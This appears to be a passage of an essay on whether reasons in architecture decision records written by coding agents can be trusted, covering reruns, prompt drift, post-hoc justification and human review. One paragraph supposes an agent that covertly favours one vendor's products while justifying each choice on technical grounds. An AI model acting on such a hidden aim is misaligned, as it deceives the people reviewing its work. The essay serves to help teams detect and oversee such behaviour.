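CHIVE mostly studies short exchanges. Its main prompts are 400 to 8,000 characters long, and answers are cut off at 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. Only about 9% of those prompts involve system instructions or tool use. The evaluation also favours clear causes. The researchers excluded behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30% of answers, then removed cases without a concrete mechanism. An architectural choice may depend on a dozen files and the results of earlier commands, and many such choices might not pass these filters.

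Long sessions are also slower to repeat. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis kept for their main test averaged 66 steps. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) restored OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to a saved point in tasks with only three or four steps, each containing several tool calls. Continuing from that point took about 100 seconds. At that speed, the 90 runs in the worked example would take two and a half hours one after another, and a day-long session would take far longer.

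A saved state can also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the model with a fixed-rule program to isolate the restore procedure, then restored five copies of each state. The copies always behaved like each other. But even though the saved states had identical hashes, the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when the failure rate was 20%.

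The missing item was the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Saving it removed every difference. None of the differences had changed the final score, so a team that checked only the outcome would have missed the problem. For the email service, the missing item might be a background program or a temporary file outside the repository. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored runs with an unedited continuation of the original before interpreting any results. Comparing the restored copies only with each other would not have exposed the error.

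Exact repetition is often impossible with commercial models. Akewar and Ranjan could not set the random seed in Codex, and Shah notes that hosted models vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. This matters less when comparing percentages, because the restored runs only need to match the original on average.

### Edits that change several things

Removing the sentence about 500 jobs per second also shortens the requirements and removes a sign that the queue is important. Changing 500 to 5 avoids both problems, but it tests how the agent responds to a low load instead of an unknown one.

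If other code depends on the text-message file, deleting it could cause errors that the agent then spends its time repairing. A better test might replace the file with a version that uses PostgreSQL. If the agent then chose PostgreSQL, the team would know that the agent was following whatever the file used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also list a placebo as a useful control, where neutral text of the same length replaces the original.

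Even in CHIVE's short prompts, unintended changes were common enough to need a filter. A model that could not see the results compared each edited prompt with the original. Of the edits that had passed the earlier filters, it flagged about 10% because they differed from the original in more than one way. When another agent repeated each edit from a written description, about 10% did not produce the same result. Both problems would probably be more common in a project with hundreds of files.

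### Retired models and revised instructions

A rerun can test the agent that made the choice only if that agent is still available. Once a vendor retires a hosted model, an outside team can't run it again. A newer model may choose Redis for different reasons, so its results are weak evidence about the reason recorded in ADR 7. A team that uses an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the model.

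The software around the model also changes. A coding agent sends the model much more than the user's request, including general instructions and tool descriptions that users normally don't see. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, call this text the instruction stack. They installed old releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode, gave each the same short prompt, and intercepted the first request to the main model. They captured the request for 1,886 of 1,911 releases.

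The user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the latest request from each agent. The rest changed often. The vendor changed the instructions or tool descriptions in 29% of updates between consecutive releases, not counting changes to dates and version numbers. Claude Code had 494 releases between February 2025 and August 2026, about 27 a month. A team that reran the agent a month after the date on ADR 7 could easily be using different instructions without knowing it.

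Some revisions directly concerned how the agent writes code. Claude Code's policy on comments changed five times. For many releases it forbade comments unless the user asked for them, and later it required the model to match the surrounding code. Release 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release, a day later, restored the descriptions. Without those tools, an agent might explore a project differently and never open the text-message service.

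Paixão and colleagues did not test whether any of these revisions affected the agents' work. Some probably did, since instructions changed how an agent arranged the same sixty rules in Sagenschneider's experiment. The vendors' records are of limited help in judging which ones, because only 48% of the code changes behind the four open-source agents' revisions came with an explanation of why the instructions had changed, and Claude Code's development history is private.

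An ADR that names only the model therefore doesn't identify the agent well enough for a rerun. It should also give the agent's exact release, and Paixão and colleagues recommend archiving the captured instructions where possible. A team can often recover those instructions later, because most old releases could still send a first request containing them. That request doesn't include instructions the agent loads during a session, and it can't show changes the vendor makes on its servers.

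## Is a record useful if its reasons were supplied afterwards?

A team that cannot rerun the agent may never learn whether the load of 500 jobs per second led it to choose Redis. How much this matters depends on whether the team needs an explanation or a justification. An explanation identifies what produced a choice, while a justification gives reasons that make the choice acceptable, whatever produced it. Brandes draws a similar distinction, citing research on automated decisions.

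If the load is real but the agent just copied the text-message service, the reason in ADR 7 is a false explanation but possibly a good justification. If the agent misread the requirements and acted on the wrong figure, the reason is a true explanation but a bad justification. A reader has to find out what happened in the session to check the explanation, and find out about the email service and the two databases to check the justification.

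### The case for justification alone

If Redis handles the queue's load and the team can live with its drawbacks, the design is sound even if the agent picked Redis at random. A true explanation of the choice, such as "Redis is common in the model's training data", may also not help a maintainer decide whether to keep it.

Parnas and Clements (1986) make a similar argument about human designers in *A Rational Design Process*, the essay on faking a rational process that JabRef's record recommends. They argue that nobody derives a design step by step from its requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn facts midway that force them to backtrack, and some people start a project to try out a favourite idea. They therefore advise teams to write the documents that an ideal process would have produced. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a polished proof instead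 of the winding route by which they found it, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true.

The comparison with mathematics only partly fits ADRs. A reader can check every step of a proof on the page, but ADR 7 depends on a load estimate and a judgement that one more server is worth the trouble. The reader cannot check these from the text, and so has more reason to ask whether anyone looked into them when the decision was made.

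Parnas and Clements also record every alternative they considered and rejected, with their reasons for considering and rejecting it. Their method lets a team tidy up the order of events, but not list PostgreSQL as a rejected alternative if nobody considered it.

In "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It", Parnas and Clements tell maintainers to rewrite the documents after each change as if the new design had been the original one. This gives newcomers a clear description but erases the history that Nygard wanted to keep. A team can keep both the description and the history by maintaining a current description alongside its dated ADRs.

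The essay's evidence is one requirements document, which Parnas helped write and which testers and maintainers still used years later. The document states what the software must do, not why its designers chose one option over another, so it is weak evidence that reconstructed reasons are also useful.

### Turning reasons into a checklist

Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding*, propose a method that works even if the agent is entirely untrustworthy. It treats the agent's rationale as a set of guesses to check:

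1. The agent starts with the claim that its code is an adequate solution, and divides this into smaller claims that would together imply it.
2. It keeps dividing until each remaining claim is specific enough to check directly.
3. Software tests whether each group of smaller claims really implies the larger one, and verifies the specific claims where it can.
4. Anything the software could not confirm goes on a checklist for the user.

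In short, each division has the form:

(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ) implies C

If everything on the checklist is true, the code is adequate. The agent's motives don't matter, because a false claim either fails a test or goes to a person.

The worked example is a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. One requirement is that the reasons it gives must not be speculative or accusatory. Software can confirm that the program produces only seven phrases, so the user only has to read those seven. The user still has to judge whether the program's risk scores follow good practice.

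The example also contains an easily missed error. The request specified a whole number as the score, but the agent's formal version of the requirement allows any real number, and the sample program calculates with decimals. Software that compared the program's score with the formal version would not detect the error. The checklist includes a step for the user to confirm that the formal version matches the request, so catching the error depends on how carefully the user reads them. Murphy and colleagues note that engineers have an incentive to accept an agent's explanation, since rejecting it may mean more programming. They describe the method as work in progress and have not yet evaluated it.

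A checklist for ADR 7 might contain these claims:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The service must handle 500 jobs per second. | Ask whoever set the requirement. |
| Redis can handle that load on the team's server. | Run a load test. |
| Losing the jobs that Redis has not yet saved in a crash is acceptable. | Ask the person responsible for the service to decide. |
| The team has time to look after another server. | Ask the team. |

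None of these claims is about the agent, so the list would be just as useful if another model wrote it a year later. If all four claims were true, they would show that Redis is adequate, but not that it is better than PostgreSQL. Showing that would require a further claim, such as that PostgreSQL fails the same load test.

### Why US courts reject later reasons

US courts are stricter when they review decisions by government agencies. They judge a decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

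The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission, which regulates financial markets, had approved a utility company's reorganisation plan. The plan required the company's managers to give up shares they had bought during the process, at cost plus 4% interest, while other shareholders could exchange theirs for shares in the new company. The Commission said it was applying principles the courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that they had established none. The Commission then argued that its own experience with reorganisations justified the order. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order. Congress had entrusted this judgement to the Commission, so a court could not make it on the Commission's behalf.

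The Commission reconsidered, gave a new rationale and reached the same result. The Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947) upheld it.

A more recent case, the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), concerned DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children. In September 2017, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended the programme, giving only one reason, that it was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision with three reasons, two of which were not in Duke's memorandum. The Court disregarded those two because they came after the decision, not because a different Secretary gave them. An agency may elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision for new reasons, but it may not add new reasons to the old decision.

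The two cases give four reasons for the rule, which apply to coding agents to different degrees:

| Reason for the rule | How it applies to ADR 7 |
|---|---|
| The judgement belongs to the agency, so a court cannot supply it. | Mostly does not apply. The team owns the design and may keep Redis for a reason the agent never gave. |
| The public can respond fully and in time. | Applies if colleagues reviewed the ADR. They could have questioned the 500 figure in March, but not a reason that appeared a year later. |
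| People can trust that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit. | Applies strongly. A model can produce another plausible reason in seconds. |
| Critics and courts do not have to chase a moving target. | Applies strongly. A reviewer who disproves the 500 figure would have to start again if the agent switched to a different reason. |

Even US law does not apply the rule everywhere. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court's reasons were wrong. A team that only wants to know whether to keep Redis is in a similar position to the appeals court, because the team can supply a better reason itself.

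Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in the DACA case that the department could reissue the decision with Nielsen's reasons, so the ruling would only cause a delay. The legal scholar Eidelson wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2021 that this prediction was wrong. After the ruling, the administration did not keep to Nielsen's reasons, and DACA remained in place. The case illustrates that people may defend an old decision with reasons they would not use to make a new one, though one politically charged case can't establish a general pattern.

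The rule also doesn't guarantee that the original reasons were the real ones. Eidelson describes how the legal argument let President Trump avoid responsibility for an unpopular choice, and how Duke did not want her name on the policy arguments. The Court still judged the decision by the reason she gave. In effect, the law requires only that a justification be recorded in time, not that it fully explain the decision.

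A team could adopt the same rule for ADRs. A later session could add the source of the 500 figure to the reason in ADR 7, preferably in a dated note, but a new reason would need a new ADR. The rule would stop an agent from changing its reasons whenever someone challenged them, but it would not show that the first reason had produced the choice.

### Questions that require the cause

A good justification is not enough to predict what an agent will do next. The agent may have used Redis in the email service because of the load, or because it copied the text-message service. The same justification applies in both cases, but the two causes could lead to different choices in the next project. A team that wants to know which choices it can leave to the agent has to find out which one happened.

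The same is true for detecting an agent's unstated aim. Suppose an agent tends to favour one cloud company's paid products. Several products are often good enough for a job, so the agent could choose that company's each time and honestly justify every choice on technical grounds. Each choice could pass the checklist that Murphy and colleagues propose, because the checklist tests whether a solution is adequate, not why the agent preferred it to other adequate ones. The team might notice the tendency by comparing many decisions, or by rerunning the agent with the company names swapped.

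### People also explain themselves afterwards

There is good evidence that records written by people have the same weakness. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

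In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence later answers. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the intended answers rose from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They were more likely to mention that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

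In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and at most 26% when later reports are included.

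Independent raters found the reasons given for the swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those given for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those reasons cannot have produced the choice.

Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

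These experiments have limits. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* acknowledges that its authors mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. A critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that the paper's review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. Choosing a face or a jam is also quick and unimportant, so the error rates may not apply to an architect who has spent two weeks comparing databases.

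Still, the findings are good grounds for doubting the reasons people give in their ADRs, but they don't make an agent's ADR any more reliable. Anyone defending the agent's record by comparing it to a colleague's would also have to show that the team can question the agent and hold it responsible, as it can with the colleague.

### What questioning adds

Asking people why they made a choice does not reliably reveal what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson recount a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord in motion. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned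 the moving cord.

Even those correct answers may have been guesses. Maier had first shown some participants a weight twirling on a cord, a hint that did not help people solve the problem. All of these participants credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

Questions about events are more promising. A colleague can probably say whether they ran a load test or who gave them the 500 figure, and the team can check the answer with other people. An agent can also answer such questions while its session is still available. When Xu and colleagues questioned agents in copies of their own sessions, the agents could supply most such details. This is a good reason to keep sessions resumable, but it does not show that agents can identify what caused their choices.

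### Who can answer for the choice

Brandes cites the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others who can question them, judge them and possibly impose consequences. A developer who invents a load test may lose colleagues' trust and have to repair the queue when it fails. These risks give the developer a reason to check the facts before writing them down.

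However, consequences do not give people better insight into their own minds, and can tempt them to protect themselves. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who said such record-keeping had changed their organisation described the change as positive, but some said colleagues had adjusted the timing and content of records or falsified them.

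An agent does not have a job or reputation at stake in the way a person does. Its developer can retrain it, but rewarding convincing reasons may only make them look better, as with visible reasoning. A team can instead make a person responsible for accepting each ADR. That person can justify the team's decision to accept Redis, but cannot answer for why the agent proposed it. They may also have approved the ADR without thinking. According to a legal analysis that Brandes summarises, English law may face the same problem, because an official may need a way to show that they did not simply adopt an automated system's output.

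A later session of the same model cannot fill this gap. It does not have the earlier session's context, so its position is much like Nielsen's when she defended Duke's decision. If it receives only ADR 7, it has to infer the reasons from the text, as any other reader would. With the full transcript, it can report what happened but still has to interpret why. Being the same model may not help much, since Mayne et al. and Karvonen et al. reached different conclusions about whether models have special insight into their own behaviour.

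A team could test its own model with a version of the photograph experiment. It would give one new session the real ADR 7 and another an altered copy in which the agent chose PostgreSQL, then ask each why it made that choice. If both answers were equally confident and specific, the team would have little reason to treat the answer about Redis as evidence of what happened in the original session.

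### Which purposes need which reasons

The table shows what kind of reason a team needs from ADR 7 for four purposes.

| Purpose | Typical question | Reason needed | Can someone supply it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Can we replace Redis now? | A justification that still holds, and a true account of which alternatives anyone tried | The justification, yes. The account of what anyone tried has to come from evidence of the session. |
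| Design review | Should we accept Redis? | A justification made up of claims that the reviewer can check | Yes, if it is ready before the review and stays fixed. |
| Incident investigation | Why did we choose a queue that could lose email? | An explanation, supported by evidence from before the incident | Only as a hypothesis to check against that evidence. |
| Predicting behaviour | What will the agent choose next time? | An explanation that holds up in other cases | Only as a hypothesis to test. |

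Knowing whether an alternative was tested can save a maintainer weeks of work. If PostgreSQL failed a load test, the maintainer should find out what has changed before trying it again. If the agent listed PostgreSQL only to fill the section on alternatives, the maintainer can start with a quick test.

When a team investigates an incident, what it should fix can depend on when the record was written. Suppose Redis crashes and the service loses 2,000 emails, and ADR 7 contains a warning that a crash can lose jobs. If an outside checkpoint shows that the warning existed before the crash, the team should ask why nobody acted on it. If the agent added the warning afterwards, the team should ask whether the agent had overlooked the risk, and perhaps require future agents to test what happens to data in a crash.

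Even a reason written before the agent made a choice may not have influenced it, so the team needs more than the record's date to predict the agent's behaviour. The team can rerun the agent with the facts cited in the reason changed and see whether the choice changes, or try the agent on a small service with little traffic before letting it choose databases unsupervised.

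## Do these records help people review an agent's design?

ADR 7 could help a reviewer who has ten minutes to decide whether the email service should use a Redis queue, because it contains specific claims to check, such as the load of 500 jobs per second. It could also make the reviewer less careful, because a design with a confident explanation looks as if somebody has already thought it through. No published experiment appears to have tested which effect is stronger for ADRs written by either people or agents.

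The closest result is old but favourable. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) describes a controlled experiment at the University of Rome "Tor Vergata" in which fifty master's students made design decisions after a change in requirements. They decided more effectively when they had a written rationale for the design. However, the experiment does not show how readers cope with a wrong or invented rationale. The template experiment by Nogueira and colleagues does not show this either, because it measured how well students wrote ADRs, not how well they judged designs.

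To test this directly, researchers could give reviewers a mix of sound and flawed designs, some with an ADR and some without, and count how many sound and how many flawed designs they accept in each condition. Both counts matter because if ADRs led reviewers to reject everything, the reviewers would catch every flaw but also reject every sound design. Researchers have run similar tests with other kinds of explanation.

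### Explanations and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people a model's answers to hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers:

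| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were right:

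wrong answers accepted = 100% + right answers accepted − 2 × correct judgements

The one-sided argument most resembles an ADR that an agent writes to justify finished code. It raised people's acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is a little too strong, since people judged slightly better with the argument than without it. Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could account for a difference of 5 or 6 points. No group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

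People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. MADR's "Good, because" and "Bad, because" lists also give both sides, but the same agent usually writes both and then argues for its own choice. A closer equivalent would be to have a second model write the best case against Redis and show it to the reviewer alongside ADR 7.

More structure may not help reviewers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants GPT-5's solutions to short problems in six formats. Some solutions contained a single planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they more often flagged correct solutions as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness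 to check. The study tested solutions of about four steps, not ADRs, but its result is a reason not to choose an ADR template just by asking reviewers which one they like.

The effort of checking also matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with a task, rather than simply relying on the AI, when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. It also cites a review by Fok and Weld, which concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For ADR 7, links to the requirement and a load test would therefore probably help a reviewer more than another paragraph about the speed of Redis. Without a link, the reviewer might need half an hour to find out where the 500 figure came from, but could accept it immediately.

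### How engineers use visible reasoning

In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 professional software engineers, recruited through a large technology company, and 10 students about the visible reasoning of coding agents. They then interviewed four of the professionals. Each participant also read a sample exchange in which Cline, a coding agent, planned a task and showed its reasoning.

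The engineers valued the reasoning because it helped them see how an agent had arrived at its output, look for errors and decide whether to trust the result. They found it most useful for fixing bugs and generating code. But many found it too long, too repetitive or full of unfamiliar terms. One admitted to getting "too lazy to read everything", and another felt the agent was "talking to itself". Some ignored the reasoning and judged the output themselves.

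Several engineers read the reasoning only after noticing a mistake in the output. One said the reasoning was a nuisance when the output was correct and important when it was wrong. That is a sensible way to debug, but it doesn't help with a fault nobody has noticed. The Redis queue in the email service would send email and pass ordinary tests, so a reviewer with this habit might not read the agent's reasoning until a crash had lost some messages.

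Catalan and colleagues measured engineers' perceptions. They did not plant errors and count how many the engineers found, so their results show that engineers consider visible reasoning useful, but don't show that it improves their judgement. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the formats people preferred were not the ones that helped them most. Ratings of ADRs have the same weakness. In the study by da Silva and Gama, participants agreed in 52 of 55 assessments with the decision that the system had extracted from their meeting, but this doesn't show whether they would have recognised a bad decision.

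Catalan and colleagues suggest showing a short summary first, with details available on request and links from parts of the reasoning to the code. An ADR could serve as that summary because it is short enough to read in full, although many people don't even read the code in full. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who program with AI, only 25% reported reading every line of generated code before running it. Careful reading had a correlation of −0.62 with accepting confidently presented answers with less inspection. These are self-reports, and they don't show whether confident answers discourage reading or hurried people read and inspect less.

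### Asking for decisions before the code exists

A team can also involve the reviewer earlier. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built a coding assistant that puts design questions to the programmer before it writes the code. It draws on the notation of questions, options and criteria that MacLean and colleagues developed. Aporia works as follows:

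1. The programmer enters a goal, such as controlling who can see the papers submitted to a conference.
2. An agent reads the code and asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Each comes with arguments for both answers and links to relevant code.
3. The programmer answers, with an optional comment. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, where the programmer can also add decisions that the agent didn't ask about.
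4. A second agent writes tests for each decision.
5. A third agent writes the code and runs the tests.

Fourteen programmers tried Aporia and Claude Code, both running the same model, on a small web application for managing conferences. They spent 25 minutes on one task with each tool, in varying order. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their program enforced, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did.

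With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules that participants described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. In one mismatch, a participant wrote that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but those users could open the PDF. Participants made about three times as many explicit decisions with Aporia. Nine of the fourteen participants said Aporia's questions had raised points they had not thought of.

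Part of the benefit may come just from having to think about the design. Seven participants voiced doubts about their Claude Code design when describing it in the questionnaire. A reviewer might get some of this benefit by explaining the design to a colleague before approving it.

Participants did not always think carefully about the questions. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because the existing code already had one. Most participants paid little attention to the tests. The study was small, the researchers evaluated their own tool, and they measured how well participants understood their programs, not whether the designs were good.

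Aporia only handles decisions about behaviour that a test can check. The choice between Redis and PostgreSQL does not fit this format well, because users of the email service normally get the same emails with either. The consequences of that choice fit better; an agent could ask, "May a crash lose emails the service has accepted?" A programmer who answered "no" would have ruled out the queue in ADR 7 before anyone built it.

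*HiLDe* (2025) describes a tool for smaller choices. It shows programmers alternative versions of the code at important points. Programmers wrote more secure code with it than with an ordinary assistant, and their confidence more closely matched how correct their code was. Both tools probably help because they ask people to choose between options instead of approving a finished argument. However, neither study compared its tool with an ADR.

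### More changes than people can review

Agents can produce changes, and ADRs to go with them, faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

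| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without a comment, because there was more to review. Reviewers do not seem to have paid less attention to AI-written code. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

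The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and poor maintainability. It is especially poor at detecting architectural problems. A developer can revert a faulty bug fix in a minute, but once other code depends on the Redis queue, the team is more likely to work around it or spend weeks replacing it, neither of which would count as a revert.

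Bad architectural choices also take time to show. Many of the designs in the company's AI-written pull requests were less than six months old when the study ended, because the share of such pull requests rose fastest after November 2025. The increase in output was also concentrated in newer repositories, where more of the basic design may still have been undecided. The flat revert rate therefore doesn't show whether the company's architecture got better, got worse or stayed the same.

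How much people review varies between projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

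An ADR can save a busy reviewer time by highlighting the one decision that matters in a large change, but it is also another document to approve. A reviewer who has time to comment on three changes a month cannot scrutinise thirty ADRs, so a team that wants careful reviews has to limit how many ADRs it sends for review.

### When people work around the records

A team may respond by making ADRs compulsory and checking that they exist. People can then start to write for the check.

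Chappidi and colleagues found signs of this in *Accountability Capture* (2025), the survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites. Although 50 respondents said that record-keeping had improved their organisation, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. The researchers listed outright falsification as something people might do, but they did not count it. The survey covered many kinds of records and did not ask about ADRs in particular.

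Agent-written ADRs would make evasion easier, because a developer in a hurry can have the agent write one to satisfy a check and never read it. Judging developers by how many ADRs they produce would make this more tempting. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance.

### What "accepted" shows

In the focus group held by van Heesch and colleagues, architects and researchers were happy to let AI draft ADRs but insisted on human judgement for the rationale. They agreed that people should make the architectural decisions and be accountable for them. One participant said that the explanation for a failure should never be "the AI did it". Another described a document of architectural rules that agents have to follow but only people may edit.

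These are opinions about what should happen, from a group recruited at a single conference. Some participants also said that in practice they accept proposals they don't fully understand, as long as a mistake would do limited damage. Van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval", in which an agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. They did not measure how common this is, but the silent approvals in the study by He and colleagues could include many cases.

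The word "accepted" in ADR 7 is therefore weak evidence of human judgement, because the agent may have typed it along with the rest of the file. Santana Junior and colleagues found that most ADRs already had this status when they were added to the repository. A separate approval from a person's own account is better evidence. It shows that someone using that account let the decision go ahead, and it gives the team a person to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that this person read the ADR, checked the 500 figure or considered PostgreSQL.

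A person may also accept a decision for a reason that isn't in the ADR. Suppose the team leader approves Redis because the operations staff already know how to run it. If ADR 7 gives only the agent's argument about speed, a later reader will assume the team leader approved Redis because of the load, and may replace it when the load falls. The record should keep the agent's rationale separate from the reasons of the person who accepted the decision.

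A short note from that person would make the status more informative. For ADR 7, it might read:

> Accepted by the team leader, 3 March 2026. I ran a load test at 500 jobs per second, and Redis passed. I did not check where the 500 figure came from. My main reason is that the operations staff already run Redis.

A reader can look for the load test in the logs and see which claim nobody checked. An agent could also write this note, so for important decisions a colleague should ask the team leader a question or two, such as what happens to waiting emails when Redis crashes.

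A team can also test how reliably its reviewers catch flawed designs. With the reviewers' agreement, it could occasionally add a design with a known flaw and a convincing ADR to the review queue, then withdraw it before anyone builds on it. If the reviewers accepted 15 of 20 such designs, their acceptance of ADR 7 would be little reason to trust it.
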